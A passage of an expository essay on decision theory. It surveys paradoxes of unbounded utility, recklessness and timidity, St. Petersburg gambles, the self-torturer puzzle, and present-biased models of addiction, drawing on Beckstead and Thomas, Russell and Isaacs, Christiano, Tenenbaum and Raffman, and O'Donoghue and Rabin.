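Beckstead and Thomas turn this into a choice among three properties, at least one of which every theory of uncertain prospects must have:

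- Recklessness: for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, however small, some finite payoff y is so large that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for certain.
- Timidity: however strictly one defines a slight decrease in probability, there are a payoff x and a slight decrease from p to q such that getting x with probability p is no worse than getting any finite payoff, however large, with probability q.
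- Non-transitivity: some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The argument starts with a payoff of x for certain. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the payoff always outweighs a slight decrease in its probability. Finitely many slight decreases can bring the probability down to any positive p. If the ranking is transitive, some larger payoff with probability p is therefore better than x for certain, which is recklessness.

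#### The price of recklessness

An agent who ranks prospects by expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. If a payoff y is more than 1/p times as valuable as x, a chance p of y is worth more than x for certain.

Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) shows how such an agent might harm everyone else. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, where a googolplex is 10^(10^100). If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terrible pain for fifty years. Satan will repeat the offer every fifty years, about 20 million times, but the coin is so biased that the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts and will keep accepting, so everyone on Earth will almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

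People often defend expected utility on the grounds that it does best in the long run, since the average result of many similar gambles tends to be close to the expected one. Kosonen notes that this argument counts against Pascal, because refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy across all 20 million offers.

Beckstead and Thomas identify two further problems with recklessness. It conflicts with plausible dominance principles once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, and it leads an agent to prefer even the tiniest chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff, however certain. They also argue that an agent who applies expected utility to her own uncertainty about values must become reckless if she gives any credence to a reckless theory.

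#### The price of timidity

A timid agent must at some point refuse a vastly larger payoff because its probability is slightly lower. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this is worse than it sounds. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new mechanism would save 10,000 lives if the ticket wins, except in 1% of those cases, when it would save only 999. That seems clearly better. The next mechanism would save 100,000 lives, or 998 in the 1% of cases, and so on. The thousandth would save 10^1,003 lives with probability 9.9% and nobody otherwise. An agent with transitive preferences who ranks this below the original raffle must reject at least one of the steps, even though each step saves one fewer life in 1% of winning cases and ten times as many in the other 99%.

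Timidity can also make the value of helping people depend, strangely, on distant events. If value has a ceiling, and wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world's value may already be close to that ceiling. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas show that something similar happens under any timid theory, if the goods in question can exist far away without losing value.

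An agent can be timid without a ceiling on value by ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold, but the result then depends on how finely she describes the outcomes. Ten years of happy life may have a probability of one half, while each exact way those years might go has a probability below the threshold. Another approach is risk aversion. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent values a chance p of a payoff y at r(p)u(y), where the function r represents her attitude to risk. As long as r(p) is positive, a large enough u(y) makes up for a small r(p), so even a very cautious agent is reckless unless u has a ceiling.

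#### The price of non-transitivity

Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. An agent who gives it up can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The tempter in Yudkowsky's story exploits this by charging a penny for the first trade and, after the last, selling the person her original prospects back for another penny. She has paid two cents to return to where she began, much as Alex did with his computers.

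### A sure loss in two steps

When gambles have infinitely many outcomes, two choices that seem sensible can guarantee a loss. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg gamble. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the ticket pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. If the game ended after n tosses, its expected value would be n dollars, because each toss contributes one dollar. The full gamble is better than every shortened version, so Lin values it above any finite sum, even though it is certain to pay only a finite sum.

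A stranger offers to swap tickets with Lin. His ticket, B, is for a separate game with the same rules, and he will add $100. The ride to his house and back costs only $50, so she goes. At his door, she learns that B has paid $16. Her own ticket, A, is still undecided and therefore worth more to her than $116, so she goes home with it. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so by going she was certain to lose $50 that she could have kept by staying at home.

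This doesn't contradict the proof about finite chains, because Lin's ranking changes between the two steps. She prefers B plus $50 to A before she knows what B pays, and prefers A afterwards, whatever she learns.

Lin loses money even when she foresees her own choices. In a second version, the stranger is coming to her and will tell her what A pays before offering her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin foresees that she will accept the trade whatever A pays. She now considers that worse than paying $50 to avoid the meeting, so she pays. But she could have met him, refused the trade, and kept both A and the $50.

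Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to a violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or endless list of separate events, each with a positive probability. If option B is at least as good as option A given each event, then B is at least as good overall, and if B is also better given one of the events, it is better overall. Lin prefers B given any particular result of A's coin, because A is then worth a finite sum. Given any particular result of B's coin, she prefers A. The principle would therefore require her to rank each ticket above the other.

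Russell and Isaacs defend the principle for infinite lists by arguing that the usual arguments for the finite version, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1954, don't depend on the length of the list. An agent who violates either version may choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another, pay to avoid information, or reject the advice of a friend who shares her values and knows more. This won't persuade people who already reject the finite version, but those who accept it need a reason not to accept the infinite version too.

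Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar case with two lottery tickets. Whatever amount ticket A turns out to be worth, ticket B is worth more on average, and the reverse is also true. If A is worth $4, for example, B is worth $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, for an average of about $4.57. Gates pays a cent to swap A for B and another cent to swap B for A. Arntzenius and colleagues do not think that such losses always show irrationality. Russell and Isaacs distinguish Lin's case, in which no plan was better than staying at home, from McGee's bets, where every set of bets Gates might choose is worse than some other set.

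### A lottery that is better than itself

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses neither a story nor numerical utilities. He starts by assuming only that an agent has preferences between lotteries and never prefers each of two lotteries to the other. He then adds two conditions.

The first is that there are outcomes O_0, O_1, O_2, ... such that, for each outcome, a fair coin toss between O_0 and the next outcome is better than getting that outcome for certain. Roughly, if O_0 counts as zero, each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before it. The second, which he calls dominance, is that replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better.

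A lottery gives O_0 with probability 1/2, O_1 with probability 1/4, O_2 with probability 1/8, and so on. A second lottery replaces each of these prizes with a fair coin toss between O_0 and the next prize up. By the first condition, every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the second lottery is better. But its chance of O_1 is 1/4, half the first lottery's chance of O_0. Its chance of O_2 is 1/8, half the first lottery's chance of O_1, and so on. The remaining 1/2 goes to O_0. The two lotteries therefore have the same probabilities, so the lottery is better than itself.

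Here, infinitely many improvements made all at once produce no net change. The result doesn't involve expected values, so it doesn't rely on adding up infinite ones.

Christiano derives a second contradiction from a weaker form of dominance if outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Suppose a lottery has prizes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair is worth less than nothing on average, so the lottery should be worse than nothing. If we instead set the first prize aside and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, each pair is worth more than nothing on average. The first prize is also good, so the lottery should be better than nothing.

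Several commenters on his post object to the range of lotteries he allows. They suggest that an agent could have unbounded utility as long as extreme outcomes are so unlikely that every lottery she deals with has a finite expected utility. She could still mix any finite number of these lotteries, but she would have no preferences about some infinite mixtures.

It is uncertain whether an agent can keep her beliefs within these limits. One commenter argues that she can't if she gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, as AIXI does, and her utility function is unbounded and computable. Some of those hypotheses describe St. Petersburg games in her own utility, and their probabilities don't fall fast enough to keep her expected utility finite. Christiano also doubts that limiting each lottery to finitely many outcomes would work. A parent's decision about how to raise a child may affect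 the child's actions in infinitely many possible situations, even if each has only finitely many outcomes.

In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence already supports a probability distribution over the value of humanity's future for which the expected value is undefined. To address this, he extends expected value theory and uses the extension to defend giving priority to the long-term future.

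### Should utility have a bound?

A bound on utility prevents these drops. Suppose Gates's utility equals his winnings up to $1,000, and further dollars add nothing. The first eight of McGee's bets are then worth about 2.00 to him, the first nine about 0.96, and the first ten about −0.02. He should stop after eight, because the large prizes no longer make up for their shrinking probabilities. He can therefore see the harm coming after finitely many bets.

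The general reason is a theorem that the expected utility of taking n steps approaches the expected utility of taking them all when utility has both a floor and a ceiling and the payoff for each result of the coin stops changing after finitely many steps. Gates's payoff meets this last condition. If tails first comes on toss 3, for example, only bets 3 and 4 affect him. The payoff of the agent who stakes everything meets it too, since her wealth reaches zero and stays there.

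A bound also keeps every expected utility finite, so a St. Petersburg gamble in utility is impossible and Christiano's list of outcomes has to end. Kosonen adds that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require a bounded utility function, so an agent who wants to keep those axioms for all lotteries needs a bound.

However, a bound may not help much in practice. If the agent who stakes everything has a ceiling of 1,000 units, she should keep betting until she has 512, and her chance of getting there is only about 1 in 430. Kosonen notes that Pascal would also accept Satan's offers if his utility were bounded but the bounds were far enough away. Lowering the ceiling makes an agent both more careful and more timid. Suppose x years of life are worth x/(x + 100), which approaches 1 as x grows. The holder of the devil's tickets should then make five trades, which leave her a 99.5% chance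 of 100,000 years. She should refuse the sixth, even if the devil offered any finite number of years for another 0.1% cut in her chance.

Many people's values don't seem to have a ceiling. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Methuselah, who cares about living longer. For any probability p above zero, there is some number of extra years such that he would rather have a chance p of getting them than a dollar for certain. Those years must be worth more than 1/p times as much to him as the dollar. Because this holds however small p is, his utility has no ceiling, yet his preferences seem coherent. McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, makes a similar point about time. If utility is bounded, there is some date so far away that one should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a chocolate bar today.

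The objection is stronger if the utility represents other people's lives. Kosonen shows that an agent who follows a bounded decision theory and takes the value of an outcome to be the sum of people's well-being can end up choosing prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. Caring less about saving one person because many others are already safe is harder to defend than ceasing to care about more years for oneself, which may just be an unusual taste.

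Arntzenius and colleagues also argue that unbounded utility is not the real source of the trouble. They divide each of McGee's bets into small bets and give each to a different person, who risks $1 for a prize of slightly more than $2. Everyone can have bounded utility and still find the bet favourable, at least if the value they place on a few dollars is proportional to the amount. Yet Ivan is certain to profit from the group as a whole. An infinite group with unlimited money between them can therefore lose even if each member's utility is bounded, but it doesn't follow that one person with bounded utility could lose in the same way.

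Russell and Isaacs offer a partial compromise. Their principle rules out any endless list of prospects that are each at least twice as good as the last, but it allows some prospects to be infinitely better than others. For instance, Maggie prefers any increase in her chance of visiting the aquarium to any increase in her chance of visiting the park, and uses the park only to break ties. No utility function with ordinary numbers as values can represent her preferences, yet she avoids Lin's losses. Methuselah still doesn't avoid them if no finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar. Russell and Isaacs admit that his preferences seem fine to them and that they are not sure what to think.

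The case for a bound is therefore strong for an agent who wants to rank every lottery, and weaker for one who is willing to leave some unranked. Either way, a bound doesn't help the daily drinker. Her utility is already bounded, and her results don't settle down as Gates's do. The drop in her utility is there before any averaging, so the theorem about averages cannot remove it.

Chance can even make her position worse. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with a point about Eve that applies to the drinker too. Suppose she resolves never to drink but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing each day. She will drink about once every 27,000 years on average, and over an endless life she will drink infinitely often with probability 1. To avoid the penalty, she needs the risk to keep falling, not just to be low. If the chance of a lapse on day t is 1/2^t,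 the expected number of lapses over her whole life is one, and with probability 1 she will drink on only finitely many days.

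## Can finitely many imperceptible steps do the same harm?

The daily drinker comes to harm only if she drinks on infinitely many days. The self-torturer in Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) seems to ruin himself in only a thousand steps. He gets $10,000 for each step, which raises an electric current by an amount too small to feel. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, once a week he can try all the settings, including the excruciating ones near the top. He must then return to his own setting and decide whether to move up by one, and he can never permanently go back down. If he moves up every week, he reaches the top after about 19 years with $10 million, and he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

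Quinn thought that most of us are in a similar position. One more bite of food gives us pleasure without making us look fatter, but a great many bites do make us look fatter. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, also treats the puzzle as a clear case of a common predicament, in which each act has hardly any effect but repeating it has serious effects.

### Adding up the pain

We can test the argument by measuring the pain in money. Let the cost of a setting be the smallest sum the self-torturer would accept for living with it, and suppose the top setting costs $12 million. He receives $10,000 for each of the thousand increases, or $10 million in total, so he ends up $2 million worse off. The increases cost him $12,000 on average, so at least one costs him $12,000 or more, which exceeds what he receives for it. This is true even if he can't feel any single increase. If each one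 cost him nothing, the top setting would cost him nothing too.

The harmful increases need not come at the start. If setting n costs 12n² dollars, for example, each increase costs slightly more than the one before.

| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net result | Net effect of the latest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $120,000 | $880,000 | +$7,612 |
| 417 | $4,170,000 | $2,086,668 | $2,083,332 | +$4 |
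| 418 | $4,180,000 | $2,096,688 | $2,083,312 | −$20 |
| 833 | $8,330,000 | $8,326,668 | $3,332 | −$9,980 |
| 834 | $8,340,000 | $8,346,672 | −$6,672 | −$10,004 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $12,000,000 | −$2,000,000 | −$13,988 |

On these figures he should stop at setting 417. The next increase makes him only $20 worse off, a loss that is easy to miss. At setting 833 he is still slightly better off than at the start, but by then each increase costs him almost twice what it pays.

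Someone who says that every increase is beneficial but the top setting is harmful overall has to deny that the self-torturer's preferences between neighbouring settings come from any transitive ranking of all the settings. Rejecting only the calculation's assumption that the harms of the separate increases add up isn't enough, because a finite chain of improvements cannot end in harm under a transitive ranking, whether or not the ranking comes from a sum. Denying that the final pain outweighs $10 million would mean that the top setting does no harm overall.

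Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, are willing to deny this. They think the puzzle arises because three claims all seem true: the self-torturer would accept any one of the offers on its own, he would pay to return from some later setting to 0, and these preferences are not irrational, separately or together. Standard theories of rational choice must reject the last claim, but Tenenbaum and Raffman think that just calling the preferences irrational explains nothing, since most people seem to share them.

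### Do differences that nobody can feel count?

The self-torturer can sometimes discover a difference between two settings that feel the same side by side. Suppose setting 40 is the lowest one he can tell apart from 0. Then 39 feels the same as 0 and 40 does not, so 39 and 40 must differ, although he can't tell them apart directly. Quinn wanted a version of the puzzle in which the increases were too small for even indirect comparison to detect, but Tenenbaum and Raffman show that no such version is possible. If comparisons with other settings never revealed a difference between neighbours, then 0 would feel the same as 1, and so the same as 2, and so on up to 1,000.

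In 1997, Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed a solution that relies on indirect evidence of this kind. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it, the self-torturer first has a trial period in which he tries the settings in different orders and describes each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He then sees how often he used each description at each setting. Since the lowest and highest settings clearly differ, the frequencies must change somewhere between neighbours. For example, he might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next 4%, and otherwise call both slightly painful. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that he should take this as evidence that the higher setting hurts more. At some point, the money will no longer make up for the extra pain he should expect.

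If the frequencies reflect how he will feel, this increase means he spends another 0.3% of his time in moderate rather than slight pain. The $10,000 makes up for that only if having slight rather than moderate pain for life is worth less than about $3.3 million to him. It could well be worth more.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels at the moment, not how he would describe the same setting at other times. This seems weak, because he has to live with the setting for a very long time, and the record is evidence of what that will be like.

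Tenenbaum and Raffman's example of smoking is harder to answer. Suppose each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing cancer and does no other damage. The smoker then weighs the same pleasure against the same small risk each time, and she would learn nothing new from a trial period. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 per cigarette, someone who smokes 200,000 cigarettes has about an 86% chance of getting cancer. According to standard theory, a smoker with stable preferences should smoke either every cigarette or none, unless she is exactly indifferent. They find this implausible, because someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to protect her health seems perfectly rational. They make the same point about a driver who slightly exceeds the speed limit when late for a meeting.

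However, the example does not show that beneficial steps can add up to harm. The chance of cancer from many cigarettes is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. Suppose we measure harm as the chance of cancer multiplied by how bad it is. If the pleasure of each cigarette outweighs its harm, then the pleasure of all the cigarettes together outweighs their combined harm. The example does challenge the claim that a rational smoker with stable preferences may never stop partway.

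Tenenbaum and Raffman also point out that the increases don't have to be imperceptible. Most people would accept a slight but noticeable increase in pain for a large sum, but would not accept agony for any sum. Arntzenius and McCarthy answer that extra money matters less to the self-torturer as he gets richer, so even a slight increase will eventually not be worth it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that by the time he reaches that point, he may already be willing to give back all the money to return to 0. But this cannot happen to someone with a single scale of value, because his total has to start falling before it can drop below its starting point. In the table, it starts falling at setting 418, long before it drops below its starting point at setting 834.

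A more serious objection is that if moving from 417 to 418 is a loss for the self-torturer, it is also a loss for someone in the same condition who will never get another offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at one of the settings where the self-torturer ought to stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't notice. It seems reasonable for him to accept. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore require a solution to respect Non-Segmentation, the principle that the self-torturer must stop before the end of the series but may accept any one of the offers in isolation.

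Defenders of a single ranking have to say that Barry would be making a mistake if he took another injection once the added pain was no longer worth the money. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore suggest that familiar biases lead us to misjudge such small differences in pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that people usually correct these biases once they see that their choices are inconsistent, but in this case we don't know which preference to change. That is a fair point about the intuition's persistence. But if the pain will last for the rest of Barry's life, his inability to notice the change on the day of the injection is poor evidence that the money outweighs the added pain.

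### Keeping to an earlier plan

Quinn's own solution is that the self-torturer, without changing his preferences, should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will prefer to go one setting further when he gets there. Quinn therefore gives up the common assumption that a rational agent never passes up an available option that he prefers, all things considered. White likewise begins with the question of when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

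Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead. He has an extra $10,000 and feels no different, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the self-torturer should have stopped at 25 because he can expect to regret abandoning his plan. If he doesn't keep to this plan, he has little reason to think he would keep to any other, and he will end up at 1,000.

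Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why he should expect this. If he is rational and knows that the top setting is unacceptable, he has good reason to believe he will stop before reaching it. They raise the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh's proposal to choose a stopping point at random within a safe range. If the random method selects 25 and the self-torturer stops at 26, he still ends up at an acceptable setting.

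Bratman's argument applies to a person who can stop only where he planned to, because leaving the plan would take him to the top setting. It does not show that 26 is a worse place to stop than 25 for anyone else. The plan solution also requires a way to tell reasonable stopping points from unreasonable ones. Comparing neighbouring settings can't do this, since each comparison favours going on. The self-torturer has to compare settings that are far apart, such as 25 and 900, with 0.

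### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. Writing a book, for example, takes many hours, but no particular hour is essential. A writer could stop to read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she did this every time she felt like it, she would never finish.

The writer never reaches a moment when the whole project depends on her next few seconds of typing. Some tasks do have such a moment. Someone who wants to buy milk on the way home may pass seven shops that sell it. He can skip any of the first six, but if he has skipped them all, he must stop at the seventh.

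Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is irrational. They call this top-down irrationality. A vague project requires an agent to do enough over the whole period, and permits her to work on it at moments when, considering only that moment, she would prefer to do something else.

The self-torturer has two vague projects, to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. He has to stop at a setting that serves both. There need not be a best one, and he may stop at any acceptable setting, with or without a plan. But if Barry gets just one offer, he should take the money, because the offer isn't part of a series that threatens his project of avoiding pain. The solution also fits an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier increases and doesn't expect any more. Each of his choices seems rational given what he knows,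 even if he ends up in unbearable pain.

The philosopher Luke Elson has objected that vague projects may produce only versions of the sorites paradox. If so, they give us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. In the sorites paradox, removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves only one. People usually respond by looking for a mistake in the reasoning rather than accepting that a single grain is a heap.

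Tenenbaum and Raffman anticipate this comparison and answer that the self-torturer is not just trying to find where bearable pain ends, since at every setting he also has to decide whether the money makes up for a little more pain. But that question may be vague too. If it is unclear exactly how bad the pain at each setting is for him, there are many ways to make this precise. Each gives a table like the one above, with a harmful increase somewhere, but the first harmful increase comes at different settings in different tables. This would explain why nobody can say exactly where he should stop, without assuming that every increase benefits him. Tenenbaum and Raffman's practical advice could still be right, since a person who can't find the best setting can still choose an acceptable one.

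### A finite but huge number of steps

In Sakahara and Sato's model, a series with a huge number of steps behaves in some ways like an infinite one. A huge number is a whole number larger than every number that counts as finite in Alternative Set Theory. Adding 1 to a finite number always gives another finite number, so there is no first huge number. Similarly, the drinker never reaches a day on which her number of drinks becomes infinite. Sakahara and Sato motivate the idea with two piles of dollar bills, one of a billion and the other of a billion and one, which look the same to almost anyone.

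If τ is huge, 1/τ is smaller than 1/i for every finite i and is indiscernible from 0 in the theory. Steps from t/τ to (t+1)/τ can therefore lead from 0 to 1 without any one of them being noticeable.

In an example from Sakahara and Sato, an agent chooses a payoff of either 2/τ or 1/τ in each of τ rounds. If she always takes the larger payoff, her total is 2. Suppose she switches to the smaller payoff in one round. She loses 1/τ, which she can't discern, so she ranks the new plan as no worse than the old one. She judges every further switch the same way. After τ switches, her total is 1, which she can easily tell from 2, so she ranks the last plan below the first even though she ranked each plan as no worse than the one before it.

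Huge transitivity rules this out, because it requires every plan in such a chain to be at least as good as all the earlier ones. The condition restores backward induction, the method of solving a problem by working from the last choice to the first. Suppose one option is best in a single round, and improving one round never makes the whole history worse. An agent can then change any other plan round by round until she takes that option every time, without ever making it worse. Only with huge transitivity can she conclude that the final plan is at least as good as the original. (Games that a player can end early need a further condition.)

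Whether an agent's preferences satisfy huge transitivity depends on how she combines the payoffs. Sakahara and Sato show that preferences based on sums satisfy it, with or without discounting, if the payoff in each round is an ordinary fraction rather than an indiscernibly small one such as 1/τ. Preferences based on the long-run average do not satisfy it, even with ordinary payoffs. Changing one round from 1 to 2 leaves the average the same, but changing enough rounds raises it from 1 to 2.

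In their example of lifestyle disease, a person decides in each of τ periods whether to eat some unhealthy food. Eating it gives her pleasure worth 1 but causes a health problem worth −2, which appears only after a huge number of periods. If she faced the choice just once, she would eat. If she values all periods equally, one solution is to avoid the food until only finitely many periods remain and then eat it, because she will die before the illness appears. If she discounts by a fixed factor, the illness is too far away to affect her choice, and she always eats.

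This resembles the daily drinker's problem less than it may seem. Sakahara and Sato note that the food is better in a single round but can make a long history worse, so it is not a locally improving step. It is like a drink whose hangover comes after a huge delay.

The example with payoffs of 1/τ and 2/τ is closer to the self-torturer's case, because the agent loses something at every step but can't discern it. Her losses still add up in the ordinary way, since τ losses of 1/τ make 1. Her mistake is to treat each loss as zero before adding them up. The self-torturer makes the same mistake if he counts every increase he can't feel as harmless.

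The finite cases differ from the truly infinite ones because they can involve a mistake about the value of a single step. If the self-torturer can value all the settings on one scale, some increase does him more harm than good, and at least one setting is best. A more accurate record of his pain would help him find the best setting. The drinker knows exactly what every drink is worth. Each one raises her utility even if she drinks forever, so more accurate measurement would not reveal a drink she should have refused.

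## What does temptation add to the drinker's case?

The daily drinker is right about every drink, since each one raises her utility. But for many real drinkers, a drink does them more harm than good. They know this the day before and the day after, yet they still choose it when the time comes. A sober companion who considered their drinks one at a time would refuse every one.

The economist Schelling, in *The intimate contest for self-command*, describes several people like this, including himself. As a boy, he admired a polar explorer and decided to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. He would wake in the night, too cold to fetch the blanket, and resolve to put it back the next day. But by the next bedtime he was warm again, and he always left it off. Schelling also describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the disposal, swearing he has quit, and three hours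 later is looking for an open shop to buy more.

### How a harmful drink comes to seem worth having

O’Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, model such reversals with a formula that Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968 and Laibson later applied to self-control. On day t, a person values a stream of daily utilities u_t, u_(t+1), u_(t+2), ... at

u_t + β(δu_(t+1) + δ²u_(t+2) + δ³u_(t+3) + ...).

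Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, like γ in the trading example, and β is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of everything after today. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If β = 0.5 and δ = 1, today has weight 1 and every later day has weight 0.5. When tomorrow arrives, its weight rises to 1 while later days stay at 0.5, so the person's preferences about it can change.

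Suppose a drink gives pleasure b on the day and does harm h the next day. With the drink in front of her, the drinker values it at b − βδh, because only the harm lies in the future. If she is planning a drink for n days from now, the pleasure lies in the future too, and she values it at βδ^n(b − δh). So she wants today's drink if b is greater than βδh, and she wants to avoid all later drinks if b is less than δh. Both are true when

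βδh < b < δh.

Constant-rate discounting can't produce this kind of temptation, because it sets β at 1 and leaves no room between the two limits.

Let b = 3, h = 4, β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The drinker values today's drink at 3 − 2 = 1 and the same drink on any later day at 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5.

| Plan | Score today |
|---|---|
| Never drink | 0 |
| Drink today, then stop | 1 |
| Drink today and tomorrow, then stop | 0.5 |
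| Drink today and on the next nine days, then stop | −3.5 |
| Abstain today, drink tomorrow, then stop | −0.5 |

Her favourite plan is to drink today and stop tomorrow. Tomorrow she will score the plans the same way, so she will drink again and put off stopping. After ten days, she has carried out a ten-drink plan that she scored at −3.5 on the first day. If all days count equally, she has lost 10 units, one for each drink.

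The harm here starts with the first drink and would be just as real for someone with a week to live, so it doesn't depend on an infinite horizon. The proof about finite chains of improvements doesn't apply to the drinker, because her ranking changes each day. Unlike the self-torturer, she can tell exactly how much pain each step will bring.

It is less clear which of her rankings should count. O'Donoghue and Rabin regard present bias as an error and measure harm by a person's long-run preferences (β = 1). Schelling is less sure that the self with the longer view is always right. He mentions people who starve themselves out of vanity and now and then decide to have a good meal in good company, and says it isn't easy to choose whose side to be on. We don't have to choose in the drinker's case, because if she will drink every day forever, then on every day she would rather have a life without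 drinking, even by that day's biased standard.

### Naive and sophisticated drinkers

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare two kinds of present-biased people. Naive people believe that they will keep to today's plan, while sophisticated people correctly predict whether they will. In the example so far, a correct prediction doesn't stop the drinking. The sophisticated drinker may know that she will drink tomorrow, but today's drink is still worth 1 to her if it doesn't affect tomorrow's choice. She would, however, pay someone to lock up the drinks starting tomorrow, while a naive drinker would see no need to.

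Prediction matters more when drinking is habit-forming. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, past drinking lowers a person's well-being today, and by more if she abstains. In one of their examples, a person is hooked if and only if she consumed the product the day before. If we apply this to drinking, being hooked lowers her utility by 3 on a day when she drinks and by 12 on a day when she doesn't. She has β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, so a unit of utility tomorrow is worth 0.45 to her today. A drink gives her pleasure worth 8 on day 1, when she is young and the temptation is strong, and only 1 on every later day.

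If she is naive, she expects to quit on day 2 and lose 12 by doing so. On day 1 she counts that loss as 0.45 × 12 = 5.4, which is less than 8, so she drinks. On day 2 she can quit at once, which she values at −12, or drink once more and quit on day 3, which she values at 1 − 3 − 5.4 = −7.4. She puts off quitting that day and every day after. By her long-run preferences, drinking every day is worth −10, while never drinking is worth 0.

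If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she won't quit on day 2, because drinking forever will then be worth −11 to her and quitting −12. On day 1, she weighs the harm of an endless habit at 9 and the pleasure at 8, so she never starts. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the incentive effect, because she abstains now to influence what she does later. It protects her only until the first drink. If something got her hooked, she would keep drinking, knowing what lay ahead.

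Foresight can also make matters worse. Suppose instead that a drink gives pleasure worth 2 every day, including the first. A naive drinker believes she will act on her long-run preferences from tomorrow. Under those preferences, a hooked person is better off drinking forever (−10) than quitting (−12). So she thinks a drink today would commit her to a lifetime of drinking, which she counts as a loss of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. This exceeds today's pleasure of 2, so she abstains.

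A sophisticated drinker may expect to drink every day from tomorrow, whatever she does today. Abstaining today would then only spare her a harm of 3 tomorrow, which counts as 1.35 today. The drink is worth 2, so she takes it. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the pessimism effect. She reasons the same way every day, so her prediction comes true. Drinking every day is worth −7 by her long-run preferences and −2.5 by her day-1 preferences.

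| Pleasure of a drink | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 on day 1, then 1 a day | Never drinks | Drinks every day | Never drinks |
| 2 every day | Never drinks | Never drinks | Drinks every day |

The pessimistic drinker reasons much like the daily drinker, who also gains from today's drink when she is going to drink every day anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the outcome depends on what they call an inevitability condition. The condition holds if the pleasure of a drink for someone who isn't hooked is at least βδ times the harm that one drink does to someone who will drink every day afterwards. Addiction then seems inevitable to a sophisticated person, and foresight makes her more likely to drink. In the example, the limit is 1.35, so a pleasure of 2 meets the condition but a pleasure of 1 doesn't.

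O'Donoghue and Rabin think that this condition rarely holds in real life, because most people who reach maturity without an addiction would have little desire to start one. They conclude that self-control problems plausibly cause severe addiction only in people who are at least partly unaware of having them.

They also measure how much of the harm comes from choosing one step at a time, by imagining "committers", who have the same present bias as everyone else but must choose their whole future consumption at the start. If each period lasts a year, β = 0.8, δ = 0.95 and the temptation never changes, a committer who isn't yet addicted can lose at most 0.23 times the later harm from one year's consumption. A sophisticated person who chooses year by year can lose up to 3.8 times that harm. Both have the same preferences at the start, but the committer makes only one biased choice.

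### Does the paradox of foresight depend on a last day?

López (2004), in *Addiction and Self-Control*, argues that foresight makes addiction worse only because of how O'Donoghue and Rabin select an equilibrium. A sophisticated person in effect plays a game against her later selves, and such a game can have several equilibria if it is endless.

O'Donoghue and Rabin start with a finite life, which has only one equilibrium, and then lengthen it. In the example where every drink gives pleasure worth 2, the drinker has nothing to lose on her last day, so she drinks. On the day before, she knows she will drink on the last day whatever she does, so she drinks that day too. The same argument works for every earlier day, so she drinks every day of her life, however long it is.

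An endless life also allows a better equilibrium, in which she drinks if she is hooked and abstains if she isn't. When she isn't hooked, she expects one drink to lead to endless drinking, which she values at −2.5, so she abstains. If she were hooked, she would value drinking forever at −5.5 and quitting at −12, so she would keep drinking. Her expectations are correct in both situations, and she gets 0 instead of −7.

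López thinks people often reason this way about drugs such as heroin. He also describes a more relaxed pattern, which is an equilibrium under certain conditions. The person consumes when she is tempted and can still recover, and abstains once another dose would take her past the point of no return. He argues that because the players in this game are all the same person, they have no reason to settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them.

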